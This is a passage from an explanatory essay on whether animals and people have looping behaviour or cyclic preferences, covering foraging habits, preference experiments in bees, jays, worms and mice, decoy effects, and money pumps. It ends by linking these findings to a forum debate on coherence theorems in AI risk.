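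The robot shows that one circuit can both maintain useful actions and cause loops when its settings are wrong. It can't show that animal brains work this way, although some of the evidence from animals fits. Drugs that increase dopamine's effects can make animals switch more often or repeat the same behaviour, and drugs that block those effects can reduce switching. These findings don't establish that a pacing bear has abnormal dopamine levels.

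### Forming and breaking habits

Habits carry a similar risk, because an animal with a habit repeats an action without checking whether it is still the best one. In *Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits*, Leimar, Dall and colleagues (2026) simulated the evolution of foragers that could form and abandon habits. Each forager had up to 1,000 chances to feed, divided equally between two environments. Each time, it chose among eight foods of unknown quality. Learning about the foods took attention away from predators and tripled the risk of death.

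The foragers kept a running measure of how consistently they chose the same food. In one simulation, evolution produced foragers whose measure moved 13% of the way towards 1 each time they repeated a choice, and who formed a habit once it passed 0.52. A forager starting from zero therefore formed a habit after six identical choices in a row. From then on it ate that food automatically and watched for predators, until it detected a cue that the environment had changed and began learning again.

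About 84% of these foragers survived all 1,000 trials, compared with an expected 62% for foragers that never stopped learning and 85% for foragers that were habitual throughout. The evolved foragers also found good foods quickly, so they gained most of the safety of a fixed routine without being stuck with a bad one. But when the environment changed rapidly and learning had little or no effect on the risk from predators, selection favoured foragers that kept learning.

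Breaking a habit is easy in the model because the cue is reliable and takes almost no attention to detect. A real mechanism for noticing loops might use more resources than it saves. Leimar and colleagues also tried a version in which a run of poor rewards broke the habit. The results were similar, but this mechanism worked less well when rewards were noisy, since a forager can't easily tell bad luck from a lasting change.

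This may help explain which loops survive. A territorial bird normally stops attacking when its rival leaves, but its reflection doesn't leave. An ant following a trail normally arrives somewhere, unless the trail forms a ring. In both cases, the event that would usually stop the behaviour never happens. Something similar could apply to people. In a statement from the University of Exeter, Sasha Dall, one of the researchers, suggested that human habits may form and break in ways that don't suit the pace of modern life.

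### Oscillation that gathers information

An animal that moves back and forth without going anywhere may be doing something useful. The glass knifefish, a weakly electric fish, likes to stay inside a refuge such as a short tube, but keeps swimming forwards and backwards within it. In *Mode switching in organisms for solving explore-vs-exploit problems*, Biswas, Lamperski and colleagues tested whether these movements help the fish sense where it is. If they do, the fish should make more of them when its other senses provide less information.

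The researchers filmed five fish for 40 seconds at a time in bright and very dim light. The fish alternated between moving slowly to stay in position and moving in fast bursts to explore the refuge. One fish, shown in the paper as an example, made 48 fast movements in dim light and 13 in bright light. All five spent more time in the slow mode when the light was bright. Data from an earlier experiment showed the same pattern when artificial signals interfered with the fish's electric sense.

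Biswas and colleagues found a similar mixture of slow and fast movements in ten other species, from amoebae to humans. In people trying to stand still, it appears as slight swaying. The evidence that the movements gather information is strongest for species in which experimenters varied the amount of sensory information available. These include the fish and humans, which both switched between slow and fast movements more often when they had less information.

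The same kind of test could distinguish other functional oscillations from unproductive loops. Small marine worms on some beaches circle in mills that resemble those of army ants. *Plant–animal worms round themselves up in circular mills on the beach* suggests that the circling gathers scattered worms into a dense mat that catches sunlight. If so, the worms should circle less once the mat has formed. Nobody has proposed a comparable benefit for a ring of lost army ants.

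### What surviving animals cannot reveal

These examples fit the calculation in which a trap's total harm depends on how often animals encounter it as well as how much damage it does each time. Animals have to divide their time between activities every day, and they seem to have ways of avoiding dithering. Few army ant colonies may ever lose many workers to a mill, and glass and cages hardly existed for most of these animals' history. This supports the limited form of Omohundro's claim, that selection removes harmful behaviour in situations that actually occur, but it gives no reason to expect animals to be free of loops in general.

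We also can't infer from the rarity of fatal loops among living animals how often such loops arose, or how often animals evolved a way out, because the lineages that died of their loops are no longer here to study. Suppose two groups of animals each have 900 living species, none of them prone to a fatal loop. In one group the loop never arose, while in the other it killed off another 100 species. A biologist who studied only the living species would find no difference between the groups, and fossils rarely preserve enough evidence of behaviour to show which group had the loop. And when a loop disappears because whole species die out, the survivors need not have evolved any defence against it.

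To see selection removing a loop, biologists would need to study one while some animals have it and others don't. The digger wasps might be suitable, since Fabre found stubborn and flexible colonies of the same species, but he didn't test whether the difference was inherited. Birds may be more suitable. Researchers could take chicks from cities full of glass and from places with very little glass, raise them under the same conditions, and then show them mirrors. If the city birds gave up sooner and left more offspring where there were many windows, that would be good evidence that selection was removing the loop. But even a strong advantage can take about 90 generations to spread, so it may be too early to expect a difference.

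## Whether animals choose consistently

Ant mills and dithering are loops, but neither requires cyclic preferences. Researchers test whether animals ever have such preferences by offering them options two at a time and recording which they take.

### Telling a cycle from a change of mind

One round of choices isn't enough to show that an animal's preferences form a cycle. As with Turocy's forager, two of the eight possible results for three options are cycles, so an animal choosing at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Even animals with clear preferences vary, taking A on one visit and B on the next, so researchers usually repeat each choice many times and compare how often the animal picks each option.

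This requires a statistical version of transitivity. The simplest is weak stochastic transitivity, under which an animal that usually takes A over B and B over C should also usually take A over C. People broke this rule in the experiment on selective integration, when their majority choices formed a cycle. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the animal should take A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of the other two choices. An animal that takes A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 60% passes the weak test but fails the strong one.

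A perfectly consistent chooser can fail even the weak test. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. She always picks the one closer to where she has just taught, which gives her a different ranking each day:

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
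| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. Her usual choices form a cycle, although on any given day she ranks the places by distance. The usual choices of Turocy's forager also formed a cycle when it used three rankings equally often.

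But changing rankings can't explain every pattern. Suppose another adviser takes the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, and the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time. He ranks the library above the alumni centre on at most 10% of occasions, and the coffee shop above the library on at most 10%. The coffee shop can come above the alumni centre only when at least one of these is true, so he should choose it over the alumni centre at most 20% of the time. If he does so 30% of the time, no mixture of transitive rankings can account for his choices. The general rule, called the triangle inequality, is

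*P*(A over B) + *P*(B over C) − *P*(A over C) ≤ 1.

The first adviser is exactly at this limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The second exceeds it, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. Passing the test shows only that transitive rankings, perhaps different ones on different occasions, could have produced the choices. A chooser can pass without having stable preferences, since someone who always tossed a coin would score only 0.5.

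### Honeybees and gray jays

Some of the best-known evidence for cyclic preferences in animals comes from honeybees. *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees (1994)* describes an experiment in which 15 bees chose between artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they supplied. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A.

A bee that gave each flower a fixed value could not do this, but a bee that compared flowers one feature at a time could. For example, it might take the shallower flower unless the deeper one had much more sugar water. If each flower from A to D were slightly deeper and held slightly more sugar water than the last, the bee would choose the shallower of any two neighbours but still choose D over A, because D has much more sugar water. The other 12 bees' choices fit either method, so they provide no evidence that bees in general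 compare flowers this way.

Wild gray jays in Algonquin Park, Ontario, faced a similar choice in the autumn of 1997. These birds hide food in trees for the winter. On each visit a jay could enter one of two wire-mesh tubes and carry off one raisin from 28 cm inside, two from 42 cm, or three from 56 cm, depending on which pair was on offer. The jays presumably felt less safe deeper in a tube. Twelve birds made 50 choices for each pair:

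| Choice | Average share of visits to the nearer food | Range across birds |
|---|---|---|
| One raisin or two | 71% | 56–86% |
| Two raisins or three | 82% | 72–100% |
| One raisin or three | 48% | 32–60% |

All 12 birds usually took one raisin over two, and two over three. If the options had fixed values, the birds should have preferred one raisin to three at least as strongly. Instead, they had no overall preference between one raisin and three. Five birds took three raisins more often than one, so their choices formed a cycle, but none of these five preferences remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 12 birds.

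The rule the bees may have used would also explain the jays' choices. The jays may have treated one extra raisin as not worth going 14 cm deeper, but two as worth going 28 cm deeper. Hunger is a less likely explanation, because the jays were storing the raisins and the order of the three tests varied between birds. These choices might also be adaptive, as in the Bristol models, since a jay that had met the same pair many times could expect to meet it again.

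The jays' average on the triangle inequality is 0.71 + 0.82 − 0.48 = 1.05, just over the limit of 1. Eight of the 12 birds scored above 1, but with 50 choices per pair, a bird exactly at the limit could easily score 1.1 by chance. Only one bird, at 1.30, was far above the limit. So most of these jays could have had a transitive ranking at every visit, provided the ranking kept changing.

If so, the jay's preferences would be transitive but not stable. The adviser's ranking changes with her timetable, which her student can learn and use to predict every choice. Nobody has identified anything that would make a jay rank the same raisins differently from one visit to the next. Until somebody does, we can't predict the jay's next choice any better by saying that its goals keep changing than by saying that it has a cyclic preference.

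### The evidence from people

The classic human experiment has the same problem. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two gambles at a time from a set of five, showing them each of the ten pairs 20 times. He counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time, and tested whether these majority choices were transitive, which is the test the adviser might fail.

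Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, some of which used options designed to produce cycles. They found violations of the triangle inequality only about as often as would be expected by chance from a test with a 5% error rate. They concluded that preferences seem generally transitive and that the evidence against this was weaker than most researchers believed.

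The dispute hasn't ended. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice (2026)*, in *Psychological Review*, describes violations of transitivity as rare and controversial but reports some in people. Its title suggests that people avoid them when they consider all the features of one option before moving on to the next. This fits the idea that cycles come from comparing options feature by feature, as some of the honeybees may have done.

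### A cycle in a worm

The clearest case of a cycle in an animal comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues put 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish, with a different attractive chemical on each side, and counted how many went each way. They used various doses of seven chemicals and a blank, making 28 options, 378 pairs and 3,276 possible sets of three.

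The researchers had repeated many of the comparisons only a few times, so they could classify just 351 of these sets with confidence. Of the 243 that involved three different chemicals, about seven (3%) were full cycles. When they included less certain cases, the researchers estimated that roughly 10–15% of sets were intransitive, but they warned that this figure depends heavily on the chemicals tested and the statistical power of the tests.

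The researchers then adjusted the doses until a cycle appeared reliably. In experiments on 14 different days, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

A group's choices can form a cycle even if no member's choices do. If the worms had been divided into three equal camps with the same rankings as the adviser's three days, the majority's choices would have formed a cycle even though each worm was consistent. To check this, the researchers retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. If these worms were a minority with the opposite taste, they should have made the same choice again, but most of them went to diacetyl.

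The cause seems to lie in the worms' sense of smell. With a moderate amount of diacetyl throughout the dish, trimethylthiazole repelled the worms instead of attracting them. Trimethylthiazole throughout the dish had no such effect on their attraction to diacetyl. So the worms choose diacetyl over trimethylthiazole because diacetyl changes their response to trimethylthiazole, even though they choose trimethylthiazole over isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol over diacetyl. Recordings from individual neurons that detect the chemicals showed some of the same asymmetry.

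This is good evidence that an evolved animal can have a real cycle. But the researchers searched for doses that would produce one, so we can infer little about how often worms encounter a cycle in rotting fruit, where they normally live.

### Options that are nearly equal

Cycles are much more common when an animal has little reason to prefer one option to another. Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, gave monkeys and mice pairs of drinks, and asked people which of two pictures made them feel better. They then counted how many of each individual's sets of three formed a cycle:

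| Choosers | Options | Sets that formed a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 rhesus macaques | Five drinks, from fruit juice to bitter quinine | 0% |
| 11 mice | Five drinks, from almond milk to bitter quinine | 0% |
| The same 11 mice | Water and four weak solutions of sugar, salt or acid | 32% |
| 25 people | Seven pictures, from very pleasant to very unpleasant | 2.8% |
| 16 other people | The same seven pictures | 0% |
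| 48 people | Seven pictures closer together in pleasantness | 4.4% |

The 32% should be compared with the roughly 25% that random choices would give. The mice probably had only slight preferences among these drinks, or none. As a group, they ranked a weak sugar solution above one twice as strong. Their cycles are therefore poor evidence that any mouse firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The same mice produced no cycles when the drinks were clearly different, so an experimenter could find mice perfectly transitive or very inconsistent, depending on the drinks.

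### Animals that choose consistently

Starlings have chosen consistently when the options differ in only one respect. Some learned five options that differed in the delay before food arrived, and others learned six that differed in the chance of getting food. Both groups passed the strong version of the test, and adding a third option to a pair didn't disrupt their preferences. With only one feature varying, the birds had no chance to compare the options one feature at a time.

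Potential mates differ in many ways at once, so they are a harder test. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) let male fruit flies choose between females from ten inbred lines, in all 45 pairings. The females in each line were genetically identical, so the researchers could in effect offer the same female many times. In two runs with one strain of males, choices were transitive in 95% of the sets of three lines, compared with 75% expected from random choice. The figure was 99% with an unrelated strain. Males that couldn't see, or couldn't detect certain chemicals on the females, still ranked the lines transitively.

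Each male made only one choice, so the result describes groups of males. Individual flies could still have had cyclic preferences that disappeared in the average. The researchers point out that both strains ranked the females similarly, which makes it more likely that the group's ranking reflects what most males prefer.

The females also influenced the outcome, since some lines accepted males more readily than others. To find out how much the males contributed, the researchers offered them decapitated females, which couldn't respond. In four of five pairings, males tended to stay near the female from the line that had been more popular in the tests with live females. When the researchers instead corrected statistically for female willingness, 88% of the sets were still transitive.

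The claim that this behaviour helps males reproduce is weaker. The researchers found that males' choices matched females' offspring numbers only when they left out one line, which was very fertile but unpopular. The match disappeared when they corrected for females' willingness to mate. The males may therefore have gained offspring mainly because fertile females accepted them more quickly.

The worm *C. elegans* seems consistent when it chooses between foods. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023), Katzen, Chung and colleagues held single worms between two streams of bacteria, one more nutritious than the other, and counted how often they swallowed from each. Diluting a stream reduced the food in each swallow. A worm would contradict itself if it took mixture X of the two foods when it could have had everything in mixture Y and more, and then, at different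 dilutions, took Y when it could have had everything in X and more. The worms' choices met the conditions for maximising a utility function.

This doesn't conflict with the cycle among odours. Katzen and colleagues note that with only two foods, a longer cycle of choices can't occur without a direct contradiction of this kind. The experiment was therefore a good test of whether worms trade off two foods sensibly, but it couldn't have revealed a cycle like the one among three chemicals.

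### When an extra option changes the choice

Many animals also change which of two options they prefer when an inferior third option, called a decoy, is added. This effect implies that the animal isn't simply giving each option a fixed value and taking the best. But it isn't a cycle, and an animal could show it while being transitive in every choice between two options.

The effect doesn't require a brain. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested a slime mould, a single large cell that creeps towards food. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* reports that starved slime moulds chose their favourite of two foods much more often when a third, worse food was also present. Hemingway (2021) cites similar effects in frogs and fish, but says biologists still don't understand well what causes them. *Collective Irrationality and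 Positive Feedback* reports that colonies of house-hunting ants are sometimes unaffected.

*Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* (Cohen, Teichman and colleagues, 2019) reports that adding a third odour as a decoy usually left the worms' preference between two others unchanged. The preference changed only when the decoy acted on a neuron that also detected the better odour but not the worse one. Mutant worms with two copies of that neuron were easier to mislead. The researchers tested whether the worms were avoiding an unpleasant mixture, but the mixture attracted them more than the better odour did alone. They concluded that the effect was a limitation of the worms' nervous system, not a useful adaptation.

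Some decoy effects have a simpler explanation. Unlike people, who can be told what the options are, animals have to learn by trying them, and a decoy that provides more food leaves them less hungry. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* tested this with starlings that chose between a large, slow meal and a small, quick one. During training, the birds also tried one of two decoys, which supplied food at different rates.

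The researchers first fed the birds different amounts without decoys, to imitate the decoys' effect on intake. The birds preferred the large meal more strongly when they had eaten less. Six birds then trained with real decoys showed the same tendency, although it fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Another six had the same decoys, but the researchers gave them extra food to cancel out the difference in intake, and their preferences did not detectably change.

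Six birds are too few to rule out a small decoy effect, but the first experiment shows that hunger alone can shift preferences in the way a decoy would. But hunger can't explain every such shift. Bateson (2002) found no violations of transitivity in starlings choosing between fixed and variable amounts of food, but their preference for the best option over the second best was stronger when a third option was present.

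Recent experiments have used phantom decoys, which the animal can perceive but can't get. Captive bearded dragons shifted towards the food they had liked less when such a decoy was present. Jarvis and colleagues (2026), in *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, report the first evidence that phantom decoys affect free-ranging animals in nature. *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions* reports an effect in mice and suggests that it may be an evolved response to missed opportunities. If food that a mouse can smell but not reach usually means there is more nearby, the phantom is relevant to the mouse. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2026), in *Sex and order of presentation influence the decoy effect*, found that the size of the effect depended on both sex and the order of presentation when zebrafish chose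 which shoal to join.

### Consistently choosing less food

An animal can also be perfectly consistent and still choose badly. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave six starlings a choice between two options, each of which led to food or nothing after ten seconds. The first gave food 20% of the time, and a signal immediately showed whether food was coming. The second gave food 50% of the time, but its signals did not predict the outcome, so the bird had to wait to find out.

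The birds couldn't use the information for anything, yet they chose the first option 99.9% of the time. They kept choosing it when its chance of food fell to 10%, and so missed 80% of the food they could have had. When they could choose directly between the signals, they strongly preferred those that predicted more food, so they hadn't misunderstood them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this preference by what happens in the wild, where a predator that sees its prey escape can give up the chase. Suppose a full chase takes ten seconds. If a bird learns at once whether it will succeed, it can skip the chases that would fail, so it spends only ten seconds per catch even on a prey type that it catches 20% of the time. A type that it catches 50% of the time, but always has to chase for the full ten seconds, takes 20 seconds per catch. The preference for the poorer option disappeared when the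 signal came only just before the outcome, which supports this explanation.

The explanation works less well if we count the time birds spend searching for prey. If a bird takes a minute to find each prey item, the first type yields one catch every 310 seconds and the second yields one every 140 seconds. The first type is better only if the search takes less than about 3.3 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that starlings ignore search time when both options are in front of them. If so, the birds' rule would work well in the wild where prey is plentiful, but it would be a mistake even in the wild where prey is scarce.

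Capuchin monkeys sometimes show a milder failure to maximise food. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* (2025) describes 12 monkeys that could take either a piece of their favourite food or the same piece plus some less attractive food. Taking both always gives more to eat, and the monkeys as a group preferred it. But some individuals showed no clear preference, depending on the quality of the extra food and the wait before the next choice:

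| Extra food | Wait before next choice | Monkeys with no clear preference |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly as good as the favourite | 10 seconds | 1 of 12 |
| Nearly as good as the favourite | 30 seconds | 0 of 12 |
| Much worse than the favourite | 10 seconds | 8 of 12 |
| Much worse than the favourite | 30 seconds | 5 of 12 |

Eating poor food takes time that the monkey could spend on the next piece of good food, which would explain why a longer wait made the extra food more attractive. The monkeys also weren't short of food, so a small piece of something they didn't much like may have been worth almost nothing to them. The experiment didn't test for cycles.

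### How often cycles occur and what they cost

In these experiments, full cycles are uncommon when the options are clearly different and differ in only one respect. They appear more often when the options are nearly equal, when the animal has to weigh one feature against another, or when one stimulus interferes with how the animal perceives another. An overall rate of cycles would not mean much, because many of the researchers chose options they hoped would produce violations, and none sampled the choices animals make in a normal day.

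None of these experiments compared how many offspring cyclic and consistent choosers had, either. The fruit fly study counted offspring but had no cyclic choosers to compare. The others measured choices or food, and an animal can lose some food without having fewer young.

The likely cost depends mainly on how much the options differ. Suppose that an animal meets all three pairs of foods equally often and has one of these two cycles:

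| Value of A, B and C | Average gain from always taking the better food | Average gain from taking A over B, B over C and C over A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 99, 98 | 99.7 | 99 | 0.7% |
| 100, 60, 20 | 86.7 | 60 | 31% |

Selection should act much more strongly against the second cycle. The mice's choices fit this prediction, with many cycles among similar drinks and none among very different ones. But any animal that makes random errors will make fewer when the options are easier to tell apart, so the mice would probably have shown the same pattern even if selection had never acted on cycles themselves.

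## Whether rivals exploit cyclic preferences

Even a cycle that does little harm could become seriously harmful if rivals exploited it, as Omohundro and Udell expected. Turocy doubted that rivals could learn enough about their victims. Most of the evidence comes from people, because economists and philosophers have studied money pumps much more closely than biologists have.

### One round of a money pump

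Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a corrupt dean in 1955 with three contracts for a new recruit. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The recruit prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only $500 in salary. But the recruit also prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. (The gray jays may have weighed raisins against distance in much the same way.)

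The recruit starts with A, and the dean charges $20 for each exchange:

| Trade | Recruit gives up | Recruit receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

After one round the recruit has the original contract and $60 less. After 84 rounds the fees would exceed a year's salary.

This can continue only if the dean knows that the preferences form a cycle and controls the order of the offers. The recruit must also not look ahead or learn from the first round, and no rival dean can be offering the same contracts for less.

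### Victims who look ahead

Suppose the recruit knows that the dean will make these three offers and then stop. If the recruit accepts B at the second step, they will pay to trade it for A at the third, ending up with A and a loss of $60. They would rather have C and a loss of $20, so they make the first trade, refuse the second, and keep a contract they prefer to the one they started with.

In 1997, Rabinowicz discovered a modified money pump that works even on people who look ahead, after some philosophers had concluded that money pumps work only on short-sighted people. Gustafsson describes a simple pump of this kind, in which the dean announces all the steps in advance. The recruit can pay $20 now to keep A for good. If they refuse, the dean will offer them B. If they refuse that too, they can choose freely between A and C.

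The recruit again reasons backwards. At the last step they would choose C over A. At the second step they would therefore choose between B and C, and take B. So the choice at the first step is between B and paying $20 to keep A, and they pay. They could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer, but they know they wouldn't have refused them all.

Gustafsson wants to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, so his victim has to know as much about the scheme as the exploiter does. Losing to someone better informed need not show irrationality. This condition is irrelevant to natural selection, because an animal that loses food to a better-informed rival has still lost the food. But the modified pump works only on a victim that can understand the whole plan and believes the exploiter will stick to it, which rules out most animals.

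### Victims who learn

Experimenters have run money pumps on real people, using an inconsistency called preference reversal. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the research. In a typical experiment, one bet gives a 35-in-36 chance of winning $4 and another gives an 11-in-36 chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. Many people choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second.

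In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, who discovered the effect, a volunteer preferred bet B to bet A but valued A at 550 points and B at 400. The volunteer refused to lower the price of A, saying that this "wouldn't be right". The experimenter then proposed selling A to the volunteer for 550 points, exchanging it for B, and buying B back for 401. The volunteer would lose 149 points in one round, and quickly noticed the loss.

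In 1990 the economists Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran a pump on 83 people, using three pairs of bets. Participants knew that they would have to make any trades that fitted their stated choices and prices. Whenever these were inconsistent, the experimenters put the person through a losing round and then repeated the same pair until the inconsistency disappeared. The 29 people who were inconsistent on the first pair needed an average of 1.7 rounds. Braga's figures also show how many people were inconsistent when they first saw each pair:

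| Pair of bets | Inconsistent among people already pumped | Inconsistent among people never pumped |
|---|---|---|
| First | – | 29 of 83 |
| Second | 5 of 29 | 11 of 54 |
| Third | 1 of 40 | 6 of 43 |

By the third pair, people who had lost money were inconsistent less often than people who hadn't, even though the second group had chosen consistently twice before. The lesson seems to have carried over to new bets. But Braga points out that participants had no chance of playing the bets. They could avoid losses just by making their answers agree, whatever they really preferred.

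An earlier experiment by Joyce Berg and colleagues did let people play some of their bets, and its results were weaker. People who were pumped averaged 2.42 reversals over six pairs of bets beforehand and 1.60 afterwards. A group that was never pumped went from 1.89 to 1.68, so the two groups ended up about equally inconsistent. The pump may have had more effect on the size of the inconsistencies than on their number. The average gap between the two prices in a reversal fell by 46% in the pumped group and by 29% in the other.

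Most of these people may not have had cyclic preferences. In 1990 the psychologists Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money, as well as between the bets. Only 10% of the reversals they could classify came from intransitive choices. About two thirds came from people pricing the riskier bet higher than their choices implied. The pump experiments are therefore better evidence of how people react to being exploited than of what happens to people with cyclic preferences.

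People also rarely face a money pump outside the laboratory. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, say that open money pumping usually occurs only in confidence tricks. They think people protect themselves more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, than by making their preferences consistent. In their experiment, people traded repeatedly in a market without a money pump, and preference reversal did not fade.

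Both kinds of protection weaken selection against cycles. If the recruit learned as fast as Chu and Chu's participants, the dean would earn about $102 in total, roughly 2% of one year's salary. An animal that refused to take back anything it had just given up would lose even less, and it could keep its cyclic preferences and pass them on.

### Rivals who undercut one another

Competition among exploiters may also protect a potential victim. Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that nobody in a competitive market makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with, even if their preferences change from day to day.

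Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example that we can put in terms of food. A man has 3 rations for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the amounts he eats on the three days, he values them today at

ln *c*₁ + ½ (ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃).

Today he gives the second and third days equal weight. On the second day, however, he will value the remaining food at ln *c*₂ + ½ ln *c*₃, which gives that day twice the weight of the next. He doesn't foresee this change. A trader can therefore sell him an even split between the last two days, and then sell him an uneven split when his preferences change:

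| | Rations with a single trader | Rations with competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first day's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second day's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader offers terms that the man only just accepts, and these leave him with less food on every day and about 5.6% less in total. Competing traders undercut one another until he can swap rations between days one for one. He gives up half a ration from the second day for half a ration on the third, and reverses the exchange the next morning. This returns him to his original rations, so he loses nothing and selection would not act against the habit.

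This protection has limits. If the man starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 rations, trading in a competitive market also leaves him with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, but this is worse than what he started with, judged by his preferences on each of the three days. Laibson shows that this happens even if he correctly predicts how his preferences will change.

The proof also assumes that the man's preferences are time-separable, meaning the value of food on one day doesn't depend on how much he eats on another. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that a competitive equilibrium, in which prices balance supply and demand, can fail to exist when preferences over time are not transitive. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the recruit, whose preferences are cyclic at a single moment.

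Competition would probably still help the recruit. If several deans offered the contracts, the fee for an exchange should fall towards the cost of the paperwork. At $1 per exchange, a full round would cost $3 instead of $60. The recruit could still keep exchanging contracts indefinitely, but no dean would have a reason to encourage it. An earlier version of Yariv and Laibson's paper, *Safety in Markets* (2004), found that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour.

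Misjudgements can also be profitable in competitive markets. Suppose an account costs a bank $60 a year to run, and half its customers pay $80 in fees that they didn't expect. Competition pushes the opening price down to 60 − ½ × 80 = $20. A bank without hidden fees would have to charge $60. If it warned people about the first bank's fees, they would do better to stay there and spend, say, $10 worth of effort avoiding the fees. It would therefore gain no customers by warning them, so the fees persist. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka discuss related cases in which firms overcharge people who misunderstand a contract or mispredict their own behaviour. These people lose money because their beliefs are mistaken, though their preferences may be transitive.

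### Whether irrational traders lose their wealth

Even if nobody pumps them, irrational traders might gradually lose their money to rational ones. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) analysed the hypothesis mathematically and found that whether it holds depends on whether markets are complete, meaning roughly that people can bet on or insure against every possible event. In complete markets that reach an efficient outcome, long-run survival depends only on patience and the accuracy of beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

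For example, two traders might bet against each other on a fair coin. One knows it is fair, and the other thinks it lands heads 60% of the time. If each divides their wealth between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they assign, the ratio of the mistaken trader's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after heads and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after tails. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, this ratio has fallen to 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%, of its initial level.

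But suppose the accurate trader spends 4% of their wealth before each toss and the mistaken trader spends only 1%. The mistaken trader's lower spending then more than makes up for their error, and after the same 100 tosses their relative wealth is about 2.8 times its initial level.

Blume and Easley found that when markets are incomplete, attitudes to risk can also affect survival and the market selection hypothesis fails. They later showed that the conditions for long-run survival they and others had identified are necessary but not sufficient. The traders in these models maximise expected utility, so none has cyclic preferences, and we can't tell from the results whether a trader who did would go broke. The results do show that a perfectly consistent trader can lose nearly everything by being impatient or wrong about the world. Also, someone who loses money in a market may have as many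 children as before.

### Exploitation of fixed responses in nature

Animals exploit one another's predictable behaviour. Male fireflies of many species flash as they fly, and a receptive female answers with a flash after a characteristic delay. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate this answer to attract males of other species, then eat them. The entomologist James Lloyd described this in 1965 and later found that a single female could imitate the answers of several species.

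The male wants to reach a female of his own species and mistakes a predator for one. His preferences don't form a cycle, and making them more consistent wouldn't help him. The exploitation also ends after one encounter, whereas a money pump returns the victim to the start so that the exploiter can profit again.

A reed warbler feeding a young cuckoo is closer to a money pump, because the warbler survives each feeding and the cuckoo can beg again. But the cuckoo's exploitation doesn't require the warbler to have cyclic preferences either, only a readiness to feed whatever begs in its nest.

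Both responses persist even though rivals exploit them. If one answering flash in ten came from a predator, a male that approached every flash would still find a mate nine times out of ten, while a male that never approached would have no offspring. Selection could favour males that are better at telling the flashes apart, but not males that ignored them all.

There seems to be no documented case of one wild species repeatedly exploiting another's cyclic preferences. This may partly be because few people have looked, but such a case would also be surprising, because the exploiter would have to control at least three options and gain something each time the victim completed the cycle. A predator of *C. elegans* could in principle lead worms from one odour to the next around the cycle that Iwanir and colleagues found, but it would do better to produce one attractive odour and wait. Flowers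 come closer to offering trades, since bees carry pollen in return for sugar, but a bee that follows a cycle among flowers still gets food at each one.

### Money pumps as claims about survival

These findings are relevant to an exchange under the forum post *There are no coherence theorems*. EJT argues there that writers on AI risk often cite theorems supposedly showing that agents without coherent preferences pursue dominated strategies, and that no such theorems exist.

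One commenter asked how strongly money pumps count against cyclic preferences. The argument seems to assume that the victim also prefers not to pay to end up where they started. Someone who has both kinds of preference could resolve the conflict by giving up either one. The recruit, for example, could stop caring about the $60 and keep the cyclic preferences.

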